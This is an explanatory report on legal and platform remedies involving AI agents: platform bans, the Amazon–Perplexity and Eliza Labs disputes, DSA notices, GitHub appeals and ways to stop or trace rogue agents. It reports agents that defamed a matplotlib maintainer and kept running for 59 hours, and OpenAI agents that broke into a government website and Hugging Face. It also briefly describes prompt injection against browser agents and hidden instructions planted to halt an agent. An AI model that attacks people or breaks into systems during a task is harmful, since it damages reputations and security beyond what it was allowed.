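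Courts usually ask whether a website made its terms noticeable and whether the user clearly agreed to them. An agent can read in seconds all the terms that people rarely read, but it would be odd to treat the user as well informed because her software had processed forty pages it never showed her. An agent avoids this problem if it shows her the terms and waits for her decision.

The agent's maker can be bound by a platform's terms if it accepted them itself, for example when its employees opened accounts to test the agent. It doesn't become a party to those terms merely because the agent clicked a button for a customer.

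Under some platforms' terms, such as GitHub's, only a human may create an account, so an agent that registers itself breaks the terms as it accepts them. It would be a poor result if the operator could use that breach to escape the duties that come with having an account.

### Eliza Labs v. X

A developer whose agents a platform has excluded may sue under competition law instead. Eliza Labs, an AI software company, and its founder Shaw Walters sued X in August 2025 after X suspended their accounts. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk's X over alleged anticompetitive actions* reported their allegation that X had obtained technical information from Eliza Labs, removed the company from the platform and launched copycat AI products. MLex's *Software developer hits X Corp. with US antitrust claims over de-platforming* (2025) reported their allegation that X suspended the accounts to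 pressure them into buying an extremely expensive developer's licence.

No court ruled on whether any of this was true. MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* reports that the two sides agreed to drop all claims. In December 2025 a federal court in Texas granted Eliza Labs' motion to dismiss the case with prejudice, which means the company can't bring the same claims again (MLex, *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court*, 2025). The dismissal is therefore not evidence that X had a good reason for the suspensions, or that a platform may suspend a rival's agents.

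A competition claim would have been hard to win, because American law generally lets a business choose whom it deals with, and the exceptions are narrow even for a monopolist. A developer has to show that the platform has market power and that the exclusion harmed competition rather than just one competitor. An agent developer who depends entirely on a platform may be badly hurt by a suspension and still be unable to show either.

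European law goes further on access to data. In 2023, the European Commission designated Amazon's marketplace under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on the largest platforms. Amazon must therefore give its users, and third parties they authorise, continuous access to the data that users provide or generate there. An authorised agent could use this access to read a shopper's order history, but the Act does not expressly require Amazon to let the agent place an order.

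Consumer law offers users less. In the European Union, a contract term that unfairly favours the business doesn't bind the consumer, but a shop that bans agents could argue that she can still buy everything herself. That argument is much weaker if she is blind and the site works badly with her screen reader. American disability law requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their policies, and an exception for her agent might count as one. Courts disagree about whether this duty applies to businesses that exist only online.

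### What platforms and users stand to lose

Amazon's best argument is about security. An agent in a logged-in account can see addresses and orders and spend money, and text on a web page may trick it. In August 2025 the browser company Brave disclosed a flaw in Comet that let attackers reach data in other open tabs, according to Search Engine Journal, and Amazon cited Comet's weaknesses in its complaint. The Ninth Circuit was not persuaded that these weaknesses justified an injunction. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity also said it had dealt with the problems.

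Users also have reasons to be careful about an agent's maker. A proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026 alleges that Comet sent Perplexity the full addresses of pages that people visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on this, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. If the allegation is true, the harm falls on users, who can stop using Comet. That is a stronger reason for privacy law to regulate Perplexity than for Amazon to block Comet on users' behalf.

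Load is a serious concern for sites that agents query constantly, as the Wikimedia Foundation found with OpenAI's millions of requests. A single shopper's agent adds little load, and a platform can prevent excessive use by limiting the number of requests per account.

Shopping agents could also threaten Amazon's advertising business, which brought in more than $68 billion in 2025, according to The Paypers. Sponsored products are worth paying for only if people look at them, and Perplexity responded to the lawsuit by saying that agents "don't have eyeballs". In April 2026, Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools, as Atkins reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026). Amazon's AI tools include Alexa for Shopping, which works in its own store, and Buy for Me, which purchases from other companies'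 websites.

Amazon can reply that Buy for Me follows the rule Amazon wants others to follow, since it identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which normally work with the restaurants' agreement. The comparison only partly fits. A delivery app advertises a restaurant's meals to the public and can damage its reputation with everyone, while a personal agent is more like a friend one customer sends to the shop. Unlike a friend, though, the agent is run by a company that serves many thousands of other customers and might one day steer them all to a different shop.

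Users have the strongest case for a right to choose their own agent where the platform's interests differ from theirs. A shopper who wants the cheapest suitable kettle has little reason to trust an assistant supplied by a company that sells the top places in its search results. If Amazon can exclude every outside agent, she must either use Amazon's or compare kettles herself.

### A marketplace and a volunteer project

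Banking shows how a right of access could work. The European Union's payment services directive of 2015 required banks to open customers' accounts to licensed outside companies when the customer consents. The company must identify itself to the bank. The bank may refuse it only for documented reasons relating to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and must report the refusal to a regulator.

A dominant marketplace could reasonably be required to admit agents that identify themselves and meet published security standards, and to hold its own agent to the same standards. It could still limit agents' speed and require the customer to confirm each purchase. This arrangement addresses the dispute over Comet's user-agent string. If agents must identify themselves but the platform can refuse them for any reason, honest developers help the platform to exclude them. But platforms that must admit agents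 that hide can't slow down or stop a faulty one.

The marketplace would lose some advertising revenue and might raise its fees or prices in response, but that does not justify letting it choose its customers' assistants. Smaller shops don't need the same duty, because shoppers can buy elsewhere if one refuses their agent. Some sellers will want the agents anyway. At about the time Amazon blocked Muse, Shopify, which provides online shops for other businesses, confirmed that Muse could complete purchases through its platform.

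The argument doesn't apply to a volunteer project. A sale compensates Amazon for serving an agent, but the maintainer reviews the developer's calendar fix unpaid. The developer also loses little if the maintainer rejects the fix. Unlike an Amazon customer, who can't copy the platform, she can apply the fix to her own copy of the library and publish it for others, because the licence allows both.

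A platform's size alone is a poor test of whether users should have a right to use agents on it. Wikipedia has no close rival among encyclopedias, but a right to edit it through an agent would place demands on its volunteers' time. A right to read it through an agent would be much easier to justify, as long as the agent kept its traffic within reasonable limits.

GitHub is a large company that sells its own coding agent, Copilot, on a service that many developers can't easily leave, but it also hosts projects run by their own maintainers. If it shut out competing agents while keeping Copilot, developers who prefer those agents would have much the same complaint as Amazon's customers. A right of access could sensibly apply in that case, giving a developer's chosen agent the same technical access as Copilot. That right should not extend to the hosted projects, whose maintainers could still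 close the agent's pull requests unread.

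## What can a person harmed by an agent do?

Shutting an agent out of a platform limits what it can do next, but doesn't repair what it has already done. A person whom an agent has defamed, or whose project it has damaged, usually needs five things, in this order of urgency:

1. Stop the agent.
2. Preserve the evidence.
3. Remove or correct the harm.
4. Find the operator.
5. Obtain repair, such as money or help with the cleanup.

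No single body can do all of this, so the person may have to use several routes at once.

| Route | What it can achieve | Speed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Stop the agent everywhere, take down its posts, pay for damage | Minutes, if someone is watching | The operator is unknown or doesn't answer |
| Project's moderators | Hide comments, lock a discussion, block the account | Often the same day | They have no power outside their project |
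| Platform's abuse report | Remove content, suspend the account | GitHub's instructions give no response time | The agent can continue elsewhere |
| Model provider | Cut off its own model | Uncertain | The victim rarely knows which model it was |
| Host of a blog or server | Take down a page or disconnect a server | No fixed deadline, even under the DSA | The host may not want to judge a disputed statement |
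| Court | Order a company to identify the operator, award damages | Weeks to years | It costs money, and the trail may end at an email address |
| Incident database | Keep a public record | Days or weeks | It has no power over anyone |

### Stopping the agent

The operator is the best person to contact, but the agent may read the message first. The matplotlib agent answered its own mentions, so a complaint posted on GitHub went to the program that had caused the problem. Shambaugh tried to reach the operator by publicly asking everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. To guard against impostors, he asked the operator to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts.

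Other people tried to stop the agent by planting text for it to read. Kim Bruning, who commented on Shambaugh's third post, reported that many people had filled the agent's blog and code repository with a string that makes Anthropic's Claude refuse to continue, and that others had planted hidden instructions there. The string is a poor emergency stop because it works only on one company's models, and the operator was using several. It may also have hindered the investigation. Chatbots often broke off when Shambaugh asked them to research the case. He blamed their safety filters, but Bruning thought the string was the more likely cause.

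A project's moderators can usually act sooner than anyone except the operator. People can report a comment directly to a public repository's maintainers if the repository has that feature turned on, according to GitHub's *Reporting abuse or spam*.

### Reporting an agent to GitHub

GitHub users, including those with free accounts, can contact GitHub Support about abuse and report another user from that user's profile page. Only a repository's owners, collaborators, earlier contributors and people with write access can use the buttons for reporting a particular issue, pull request or comment. Everyone else can use a contact form. GitHub's instructions have no separate category for agents.

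False accusations don't fit GitHub's more specific procedures very well. Its *Submitting content removal requests* describes policies for copyright, trademarks and private information. Another procedure is open only to government officials, who must cite a law or court order. Unless the agent has also published private data, a person it falsely accuses would normally have to report the accusation as abuse or illegal content.

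Reporting accounts one by one also works badly when there are many of them. A reader of Shambaugh's blog described deleting a social media page after a stalker programmed about 300 bots to send insults to it.

### Keeping the evidence

If a report succeeds, the platform may remove the evidence, so the victim should save everything before sending the report. The most useful copies show the full page, its address and the date. A copy made by an independent web archive is better than a screenshot, which the victim could have edited. The victim should also ask the platform to preserve records that outsiders can't see, such as login times and the IP addresses the account used, because companies often delete these after a while.

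Public records can help a person harmed by an agent find out what it did. Robert Lehmann, who answered Shambaugh's request for help, showed him how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh then collected a fuller set of data, found the 59-hour stretch of activity, and published the files so that others could check his work.

Preserving a public record can prolong the harm. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, but as long as the attack stayed online, new readers could find it without seeing his reply. If GitHub had deleted everything, he would have found it harder to prove what the agent had done.

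A platform could remove a harmful post and still preserve the evidence by suspending the account, replacing the post with a dated notice, and storing the original and its logs privately. The victim, the operator and a court could then ask for access. The platform would need to set a time limit on storage, since data protection law restricts how long companies can keep personal information.

Incident databases preserve published accounts of incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post about the operator and links it to Incident 1373, the database's entry for the matplotlib case. That copy could outlast his blog, but it contains none of GitHub's private logs, and no one is required to respond to it.

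### Notices under Article 16 of the DSA

In the European Union, a victim can send a formal notice to the company that hosts the content. Article 16 of the DSA, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), applies to hosting services of every size and lets "any individual or entity" complain, whether or not they are a customer. The host must make it easy to submit a notice that contains:

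- an explanation of why the content is illegal
- its exact location, such as a web address
- the complainant's name and email address, except in reports about certain sexual offences against children
- a statement that the complainant believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

The host must confirm receipt, decide without being arbitrary, and tell the complainant the result and how to contest it. It must also disclose whether it used automation to handle the notice. Article 16 requires the host to be "timely" but sets no specific deadline.

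A valid notice does not oblige the host to remove the content. A host that knows about illegal content can lose its protection from liability, but a notice establishes such knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Suppose an agent falsely accuses a maintainer of taking money from a rival company. The host cannot easily check this. Attaching evidence, such as a letter from the company, makes removal more likely, but the host may still decide that only a court can settle the dispute.

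According to Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026), lawyers and private individuals cited the DSA to demand that the company behind WordPress.com remove allegedly defamatory posts. Automattic routinely resisted demands that it thought would undermine free expression. It also tells users about complaints against them unless the law forbids it.

Article 16 covers only illegal content, so it does not help against a flood of legal but worthless pull requests. It also deals with specific items and does not require the host to stop the agent that posted them. Article 23 requires online platforms to suspend, after a warning, users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content", but one false post would not be enough.

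If a platform rejects the notice, the complainant has at least six months to challenge the decision for free, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the challenge. The complainant can also go to an independent dispute settlement body, which normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a highly complex case. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counted more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible. Platforms must take part in good faith but don't have to follow the body's decisions. Platforms that are micro or small businesses are exempt from both procedures. These reviews may correct a bad decision, but they are too slow to stop a false story from spreading.

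Harmful content can spread before a platform removes it, even when the removal is quick. In 2018 someone posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The company removed it in less than an hour (Brodersen, *CJEU ruling imposes strict data protection obligations on online marketplace operators*), but it had already spread to other websites (GALA, *CJEU Russmedia platforms responsible for personal data in advertisements*).

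The woman relied on data protection law, which gives some victims another way to act against a host. IDPC's *Data protection* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, explains that the EU's highest court ruled that the marketplace is responsible for personal data in its advertisements. Before publication, the marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and verify that the advertiser is the person the data describes. It is less clear how far this reasoning would help someone an agent criticised on a blog, because the data may not be sensitive and the post is not an advertisement.

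### Complaining to a model provider

The main model providers accept some complaints from people who are not their customers, but their forms are designed for reporting content, not an agent's actions on another company's website. Anthropic invites the public to report material that a user has shared or that they have received in Claude's output (*Report, block, and remove content from Claude*). OpenAI accepts reports of illegal content and breaches of its policies, and asks for web addresses where available (*Report Content*). People can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. Mistral requires a name and email address for most reports but promises not to pass them to third parties (*How can I report harmful or illegal content*).

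If an agent posts an accusation on GitHub, the model provider can't edit the page. The provider would have to identify the customer whose agent wrote the text, perhaps by searching its stored outputs for the same words. It could then warn the customer or cut off their access. This only works if the provider has kept the output and the victim has guessed the right company. Nobody can cut off access to an open model that runs on the operator's own computer.

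Complainants may not get an answer. The advocacy group Center for Countering Digital Hate reports a test of this in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and concerned harmful content rather than agents, but the result gives victims little reason to rely on complaints alone.

When an agent's provider is also its operator, a harmed person can identify the operator but may still learn of the harm late. By late September 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. One agent broke into an Australian government website on 18 June, and the government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to disclose the break-in to it, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*

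Such delays seem to be common. The security company Manifold collected 59 public reports of agents causing harm their operators did not intend. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 12% of the reports gave the exact model and version, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The real delays may be longer, since the collection can't include incidents that nobody disclosed. People who don't know that an agent has harmed them can't complain, and the logs they need may be gone by the time they find out.

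### Asking a court for the operator's name

A court can force a company to reveal what it knows about an anonymous user. In the United States, the victim can usually sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for permission to demand records from the platform. Courts often require some evidence that the claim is sound and an attempt to notify the user, who can object. English courts can order a company that became involved in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer.

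One order may not be enough. GitHub might supply an email address and the internet addresses used to access the account. The victim might then need a second order against the email service, or against the cloud company that rented out the machine and could have a name in its payment records. The search can still fail if the email address was disposable, the company is abroad or the log has expired. The victim also has limited time, normally one year to sue for defamation in both California and England.

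Victims may be tempted to identify the agent's operator themselves. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and demographics but kept them private to avoid starting a "witch hunt". That was wise, since such clues can easily point to an innocent person.

### The matplotlib case, hour by hour

The agent's 59-hour run gives a timetable for checking which routes were open to Shambaugh:

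- **Hour 8.** The attack appeared. Matplotlib's maintainers could hide the agent's comment and block its account at once. Shambaugh could report both the account and the attack to GitHub, because the agent kept its blog in a repository there.
- **Later the same day.** Shambaugh's blog post was the only correction he could publish without anyone else's agreement.
- **Up to hour 59.** The agent remained active for another 51 hours, during which GitHub could have suspended its account.
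- **The following days.** Besides appealing publicly to the operator, Shambaugh could have started a court case, but a court would probably not have ordered disclosure that quickly.
- **About day six.** Once the operator had come forward, Shambaugh could ask them directly to shut the agent down.

If the operator's account is true, the agent passed the complaints on to the operator, who chose not to stop it. Delivering them faster would not have changed that. Someone else needed the power to halt the agent while the operator decided what to do.

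No route produced a name. Matplotlib's moderators had no private information about the account. GitHub may have had useful connection records, but platforms don't normally give these to a complainant without a legal order. The model providers may have had payment details, but Shambaugh didn't know which companies to ask, and he would have had to find out before a court could force them to answer.

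### Undoing an agent's actions

Someone also has to clean up what the agent changed. Manita and Amari point out that two frameworks for managing AI risks, from NIST and the University of California, Berkeley, call for a systematic way to reverse an agent's actions. None of the six open-source policies they compared provides one.

Some of an agent's actions are harder to reverse than others. A maintainer can close a pull request with one click. A merged change is harder to remove if other code now depends on it, and users who installed the faulty version need an update. Nobody can recall the emails GitHub sent when the agent posted a comment. Wikipedia keeps every page's history, so editors can restore an earlier version, but they first have to find the affected pages. Some of OpenAI's agents also left cleanup work on public wikis by using pages as message boards.

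GitHub could make cleanup easier because it has a record of everything an account has done on its service. After suspending an agent, it could send each affected project a list of the agent's comments, open pull requests and merged changes, with tools to hide, close or reverse them. Maintainers should still approve each reversal, since some of the work may be good. If the agent's operator is known, they should do as much of the checking as possible.

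### A report category and an operator contact

Manita and Amari propose a separate "autonomous agent" category for reporting accounts. A special form could ask whether the agent is still active, where else it has acted and whether anyone has reached its operator. Staff could deal first with agents that are still causing harm, and GitHub could count reports about agents. The category would help little if these reports waited in the same queue as spam.

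Shambaugh has called for rules that make agents traceable to their operators and require platforms to enforce this. Article 30 of the DSA is a model for one part of such a system. Before a trader can sell to consumers in the EU, a marketplace must collect the trader's contact details, payment account details and a copy of an identification document. The marketplace must try to verify this information, suspend traders who don't correct mistakes in it, and publish each trader's name and contact details.

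Publishing that much would be excessive for a hobbyist who runs an agent. A platform could instead keep one tested address private and forward complaints to it. The platform might give the operator 24 hours to answer an urgent complaint and a week to answer any other, and pause the agent's write access if the operator misses the deadline. The operator should have to confirm the reply through a login the agent can't use, or the agent might answer for them.

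Pausing an agent when nobody is available to answer for it is a reasonable precaution, though it might seem harsh on an operator who is ill or on holiday. The operator can restart the agent later. The greater weakness is that the rule covers only agents that their operators declare or the platform detects.

### A stop control for outsiders

Wikipedia can let any registered editor halt a bot because its editors share responsibility for the site. A similar button for every GitHub user would be too easy to abuse. GitHub could instead give that power to maintainers of projects where the agent has acted. If maintainers of three unrelated projects blocked the agent within a day, for example, GitHub could pause the account everywhere for 24 hours while staff investigated.

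Such a pause would have stopped the matplotlib agent from opening more pull requests and updating its blog on GitHub. But at first only matplotlib had a strong reason to block the agent, so staff would also need the power to act on one serious report. The pause would not affect accounts on other websites or shut down the agent itself. An innocent operator would lose only a day's work, so a pause is much easier to justify than an immediate suspension.

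### Hotlines

Two hotlines for reporting misbehaving agents opened in September 2026. Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen* reports that both mainly let agents inform on other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, created one for agents with very limited internet access. The other also takes reports from people. Both hotlines can pass on a warning but can't stop an agent. They had received three reports in total when Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* appeared, two of them about the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models.

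In *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a public portal for complaints to US state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law. The complaints could reveal a company's repeated failures, though Frazier acknowledges that the people who report may not be typical. The proposal is aimed at consumers of AI products, but a maintainer attacked by an agent may never have used the product.

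Hotlines run by model providers would be more useful in an emergency, because a provider can cut off its own model. Providers could share a single form so that the victim wouldn't need to guess which company to contact. Each provider would check whether its model had produced the text and tell the victim whether the company had taken action, without naming its customer. However, several companies would then see a complaint that might contain sensitive information.

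### Insurance and deposits

A person who wins a claim is compensated only if the defendant can pay. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts in Washington discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. This US law requires nuclear plants to carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident. The model suits large AI companies better than individual operators, because nuclear plants are few and have known owners, while anyone with a computer can run an agent.

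Insurance also doesn't help if the victim can't find the insured person. Many countries have a fund that compensates people hit by untraced drivers. Model providers could pay into a similar fund for victims of agents. The fund would have to decide whether an agent caused the harm, and it would need to limit payments to discourage fraud.

A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested charging agents the equivalent of $100 in Bitcoin for each pull request. Another reader worried that a determined agent might extort the money from people. A refundable deposit would be fairer than a fee, and it could discourage an operator from sending twenty careless pull requests at once. But $100 is a lot for some honest contributors and far too little to compensate someone for a ruined reputation. Projects shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, because that would give them a financial reason to reject good work.

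### False and malicious reports

The faster a platform acts on complaints, the more useful false complaints become to someone who wants to silence a critic or stop a competitor's agent. AI also makes them easier to produce. In the second half of 2025, Automattic processed 838 reports from one company, Enforcity, and could not act on them. Enforcity had sent large numbers of AI-generated copyright notices about material Automattic did not host.

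Some safeguards against unfounded reports already exist. Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices from people who often send manifestly unfounded ones. Anthropic reserves the right to do the same. The hosting company Scaleway warns in its *Abuse notice* that knowingly making a false report to get content removed can lead to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine.

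Platforms seem to rarely use the DSA's safeguard against false notices. Maynard, in *DSA appeals do they work*, found that the largest platforms imposed only 438 suspensions for unfounded notices in the second half of 2025, compared with more than 1.6 million for unfounded complaints about their own decisions, almost all at YouTube. The platforms reported these figures themselves, and the figures don't show whether false notices are rare or usually go unpunished.

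The DSA also gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with proven expertise in finding illegal content. They can lose this status if their notices are unreliable. An organisation that supports open-source maintainers could apply for the status, then check a volunteer's evidence and submit the notice, although this would help only with illegal content.

A platform should require more evidence for more severe action against a reported agent. One credible report with a link could justify a short pause, but the platform should give the operator a chance to respond before suspending the agent permanently. A hundred copies of the same accusation should count as one report. The platform should keep the complainant's name from the operator where it can, because an agent that reads the operator's messages might retaliate.

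People will also accuse one another of being agents. In the comments under Shambaugh's last post, readers dismissed someone named Curtis as a bot, and a reply under the same name objected that the readers had no proof. Platforms should therefore use report forms to ask what an account did, and investigate for themselves whether it belongs to an agent.

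## How can the operator of a blocked agent appeal?

Even a careful platform will sometimes block the wrong account or punish a small fault too heavily. The operator can ask for a review. Who reviews the decision, and on what grounds, depends on whether a maintainer, a community or a platform made it.

### A closed pull request, a ban and a suspension

Suppose the developer with the calendar problem runs into all three. A maintainer closes her agent's pull request. The agent argues in the comments, so the project blocks its account. Other projects then report the agent, and GitHub suspends the account.

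The operator is least likely to get a review of the decision to close the pull request. She can comment on it or ask another maintainer to look again, but few projects have a formal appeal procedure, and nobody has to reply.

The project's ban does more damage because it also stops the account from reporting bugs or joining discussions. Large communities often let someone uninvolved review a ban. On English Wikipedia, a blocked user can post a request on their talk page, and an administrator who didn't impose the block normally decides it. But a small project may have only two maintainers, both of whom took part in the argument, so no uninvolved maintainer can review the ban.

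In August 2026, GitHub announced in *Better tools for managing blocked users* that an organisation's administrators can now see who applied a block and when it expires, filter blocks by reasons such as spam or harassment, and add private notes. This makes old bans easier to reconsider, because a maintainer who wasn't there at the time can find out what happened. The notes are for moderators, though, so the developer would still have to ask why the project blocked her agent.

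GitHub's own appeal procedure covers only the suspension.

### What a project owes the people it turns away

An open-source licence lets the developer keep using the calendar fix in her own copy of the library, but it doesn't oblige the maintainers to accept it. If they merge it, they will probably have to maintain it for years after the developer and her agent have moved on. That is a good reason to leave the choice to them, even when the fix is correct.

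A right to appeal every refusal would also be impossible to staff. Agents started about 110 million pull requests in September 2026, and developers merged about 90% of pull requests involving agents within two weeks, according to @IT. That leaves roughly 11 million unmerged. Many of these were in developers' own repositories, and some were still waiting for a reply. But if operators appealed only one in a thousand, and each appeal took 20 minutes to review, maintainers would spend almost 3,700 hours on a single month's appeals.

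Even when fairness doesn't require a merge or a hearing, a project should apply its published rules to everyone and say which rule it relied on. A standard reply with a link to the rule is enough, and it gives an argumentative agent less to dispute than a personal explanation would. The project should also correct clear factual mistakes. If a maintainer closes a pull request because it looks machine-written, and the contributor shows that she wrote it herself, the maintainer should judge it under the rules for people.

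A ban calls for more care, especially at a project that many employers know, where a contributor's public record can affect her career. An end date helps, because a mistaken ban that expires after three months ends without a review. For a permanent ban, someone who wasn't part of the dispute should read the exchange, if the project has such a person. None of this gives the agent a right to take part. A project that excludes all agents doesn't owe a further answer to an operator who argues only that her agent is a good one.

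### Appealing to GitHub

The developer can contest the suspension through a form described in GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement*. She has six months from the decision, after which GitHub may refuse to consider an appeal. GitHub will reverse or change its decision if she gives it sufficient grounds to find one of three things:

- **GitHub's decision was mistaken.** She might show that a different account posted the comments that people reported.
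- **The content or conduct was neither illegal nor against GitHub's terms.** Her agent may have opened a single polite pull request at a project that bans agents, which breaks only the project's rules.
- **A milder measure would have been enough.** A software fault may have made the agent post the same comment 40 times in ten minutes, after which she stopped it and apologised.

An appeal on the last ground can resemble a request for reinstatement, since someone who asks for a lighter penalty may admit the violation. The developer with the repeated comments could therefore appeal against the severity of the suspension, or accept it and ask for reinstatement. Asking for reinstatement is safer if the facts are clearly against her, because she doesn't have to prove GitHub wrong. But GitHub says only that it may restore such an account, depending on the circumstances and how serious the violation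 was.

GitHub can see what the agent posted but not what the developer told it to do, so her best evidence is on her own computer: the instructions, the framework's logs, and a record of when she stopped the agent and what she changed. She should save these at once, because a framework may overwrite its logs well before the six months are up.

People at GitHub decide all appeals. If the reviewer also made the original decision and stands by it, a different staff member reviews the appeal independently. A reviewer who didn't make the original decision can reject the appeal alone. GitHub promises a final decision on every "legitimate" appeal, but its procedure doesn't define "legitimate" or set a deadline for the decision.

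### What GitHub's figures count

Under the heading "Appeals and reinstatements", GitHub's *Transparency Center* has listed 8,829 accounts hidden, 182 accounts restricted and 30,371 projects disabled. These labels describe restrictions that GitHub imposed, so the figures can't be taken as counts of successful appeals.

These totals are undated and may not be the latest. GitHub's *Developer policy update* announced full-year data for 2025, with clearer charts of restrictions, appeals and reinstatements. A September post by Tucker (2026), also called *Developer policy update*, introduced newer data. The totals are useful mainly for showing scale.

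Even a count of restored accounts would not show how many appeals succeeded, because GitHub also restores accounts whose owners accept the decision. GitHub's *Appeals and other reinstatements* explains that in many cases the owner removed the offending content and promised to follow the terms. Some reinstatements are unrelated to conduct. For example, GitHub restricted some users under American trade sanctions while they were travelling and restored their access when they came home.

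The abuse data also leave out spam, phishing and malware. If an agent floods projects with comments, those comments may well count as spam, so the data probably omit many operators in the developer's position.

She can also use the same document to challenge the severity of the penalty. GitHub tries to restrict as little as it can. It may disable one project, hide an account's public content but let its owner log in, or lock the owner out but let others keep using the code. If her agent's only offence was the way it commented, she can argue that GitHub did not need to take down the agent's repositories.

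### Rights under the Digital Services Act

An operator who lives or has their business in the European Union can also rely on the DSA, wherever GitHub is located. The DSA gives rights to a "recipient of the service", which the text published by the Council of the European Union defines as a natural or legal person who uses the service. The developer or her company can therefore complain about GitHub's decision, but the agent has no standing to appeal in its own name. She can also authorise an organisation to exercise her rights, which could help if she has neither the time nor the legal knowledge.

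**Article 17 requires reasons.** When a hosting service removes content or suspends an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must explain:

- what the restriction covers, and for how long where that is relevant
- the facts behind it, including whether someone's notice prompted it
- whether the service used automation to find the content or make the decision
- which law or which term the content broke, and why
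- how to contest the decision.

The explanation must arrive by the time the restriction takes effect. GitHub's terms let it suspend an account with or without a reason, but it must still explain the suspension. A service owes no explanation if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content was deceptive, high-volume and commercial. The operator of an agent that posted thousands of fake discount offers would therefore get no explanation, but an operator whose agent posted unwanted bug fixes probably would.

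The wording covers restrictions based on the information a user provided, which leaves a gap for agents. If GitHub suspends an account because a bot registered it or because it sent too many requests, GitHub could argue that the problem was behaviour, not information. Appeals Centre Europe, a body that settles disputes under the DSA, reports that some platforms have already made a similar argument, claiming that Article 21 does not cover repeatedly sharing possibly violating content. The Centre calls this claim incorrect.

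Article 20 requires platforms to have an internal complaint procedure, which an operator can use to challenge a suspension. Victims use the same procedure to challenge a rejected notice. It must be free and available for at least six months. The platform has to reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that the content was permissible or that the conduct didn't justify the measure. GitHub's three grounds follow this rule closely. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform must give reasons for the outcome.

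Article 21 lets the operator take the dispute to any certified outside body that handles disputes about the platform. She pays nothing or a nominal fee, and if she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith. The platform may refuse to take part if a body has already resolved a dispute about the same content on the same grounds. The platform doesn't have to follow the body's decision, but she can go to court at any stage.

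**Article 23 limits abuse of these rights.** If someone frequently files manifestly unfounded complaints, the platform must, after a warning, stop processing their complaints for a reasonable time. It must consider how many unfounded complaints the person filed, what share of their complaints were unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. If the developer lets her agent file 200 groundless appeals, GitHub could ignore the next one even if it is justified. Maynard counted 1.6 million suspensions of this type, almost all at YouTube, which suggests that at least one large platform applies the rule on a large scale. The rule works less well against someone who opens a new account after every warning.

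Micro and small businesses are exempt from Articles 20, 21 and 23, unless their service counts as a very large platform under the DSA. To qualify, a business must have fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Article 17 still applies, so a small code-hosting company has to explain a suspension but needn't provide a way to contest it. These rules don't normally help the developer against a project on GitHub, because GitHub is the hosting service and the project's maintainers block accounts under their own rules. A project that runs its own public server might count as a hosting service, but it would usually be small enough for the exemption.

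### How often appeals succeed

Appeals Centre Europe has the most detailed recent figures. It handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, so the developer would need a different body for GitHub. In the year to March 2026, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could examine the content. The figure was 52% for removed content and 63% for content that a platform had left up after a complaint.

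Suspended users did less well, winning 35% of the fewer than 150 account cases in which the body reviewed the evidence. Only users who thought their case worth taking to an outside body did so, and only a fraction of them got a review, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of all suspensions are wrong.

Most suspended users got no real review. Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last item that led to the suspension, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide in the user's favour by default. It issued 7,378 default decisions across all types of dispute, mainly in cases about suspended accounts. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Including default decisions, the body ruled against platforms in 88% of cases, which mostly reflects their failure to send evidence. Its first report, which covered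 the period to August 2025, put the equivalent figure at more than three-quarters.

A default decision may change nothing, since the platform can ignore it and the user still doesn't know whether the suspension was justified. The system can work when a platform cooperates. In March 2025, a Romanian user whom TikTok had suspended for hate speech filed a dispute. TikTok supplied the post in May, the body found that the post didn't degrade anyone in a protected group, and TikTok reported that it had carried out the decision. Decisions took 65 days on average.

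When a person appeals a suspension over one post, a reviewer can examine that post. But an agent's operator may face a complaint about 500 comments across 80 projects, each harmless by itself. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from the last comment alone, so a body that took such cases would need a sample of the agent's activity and some measure of its volume.

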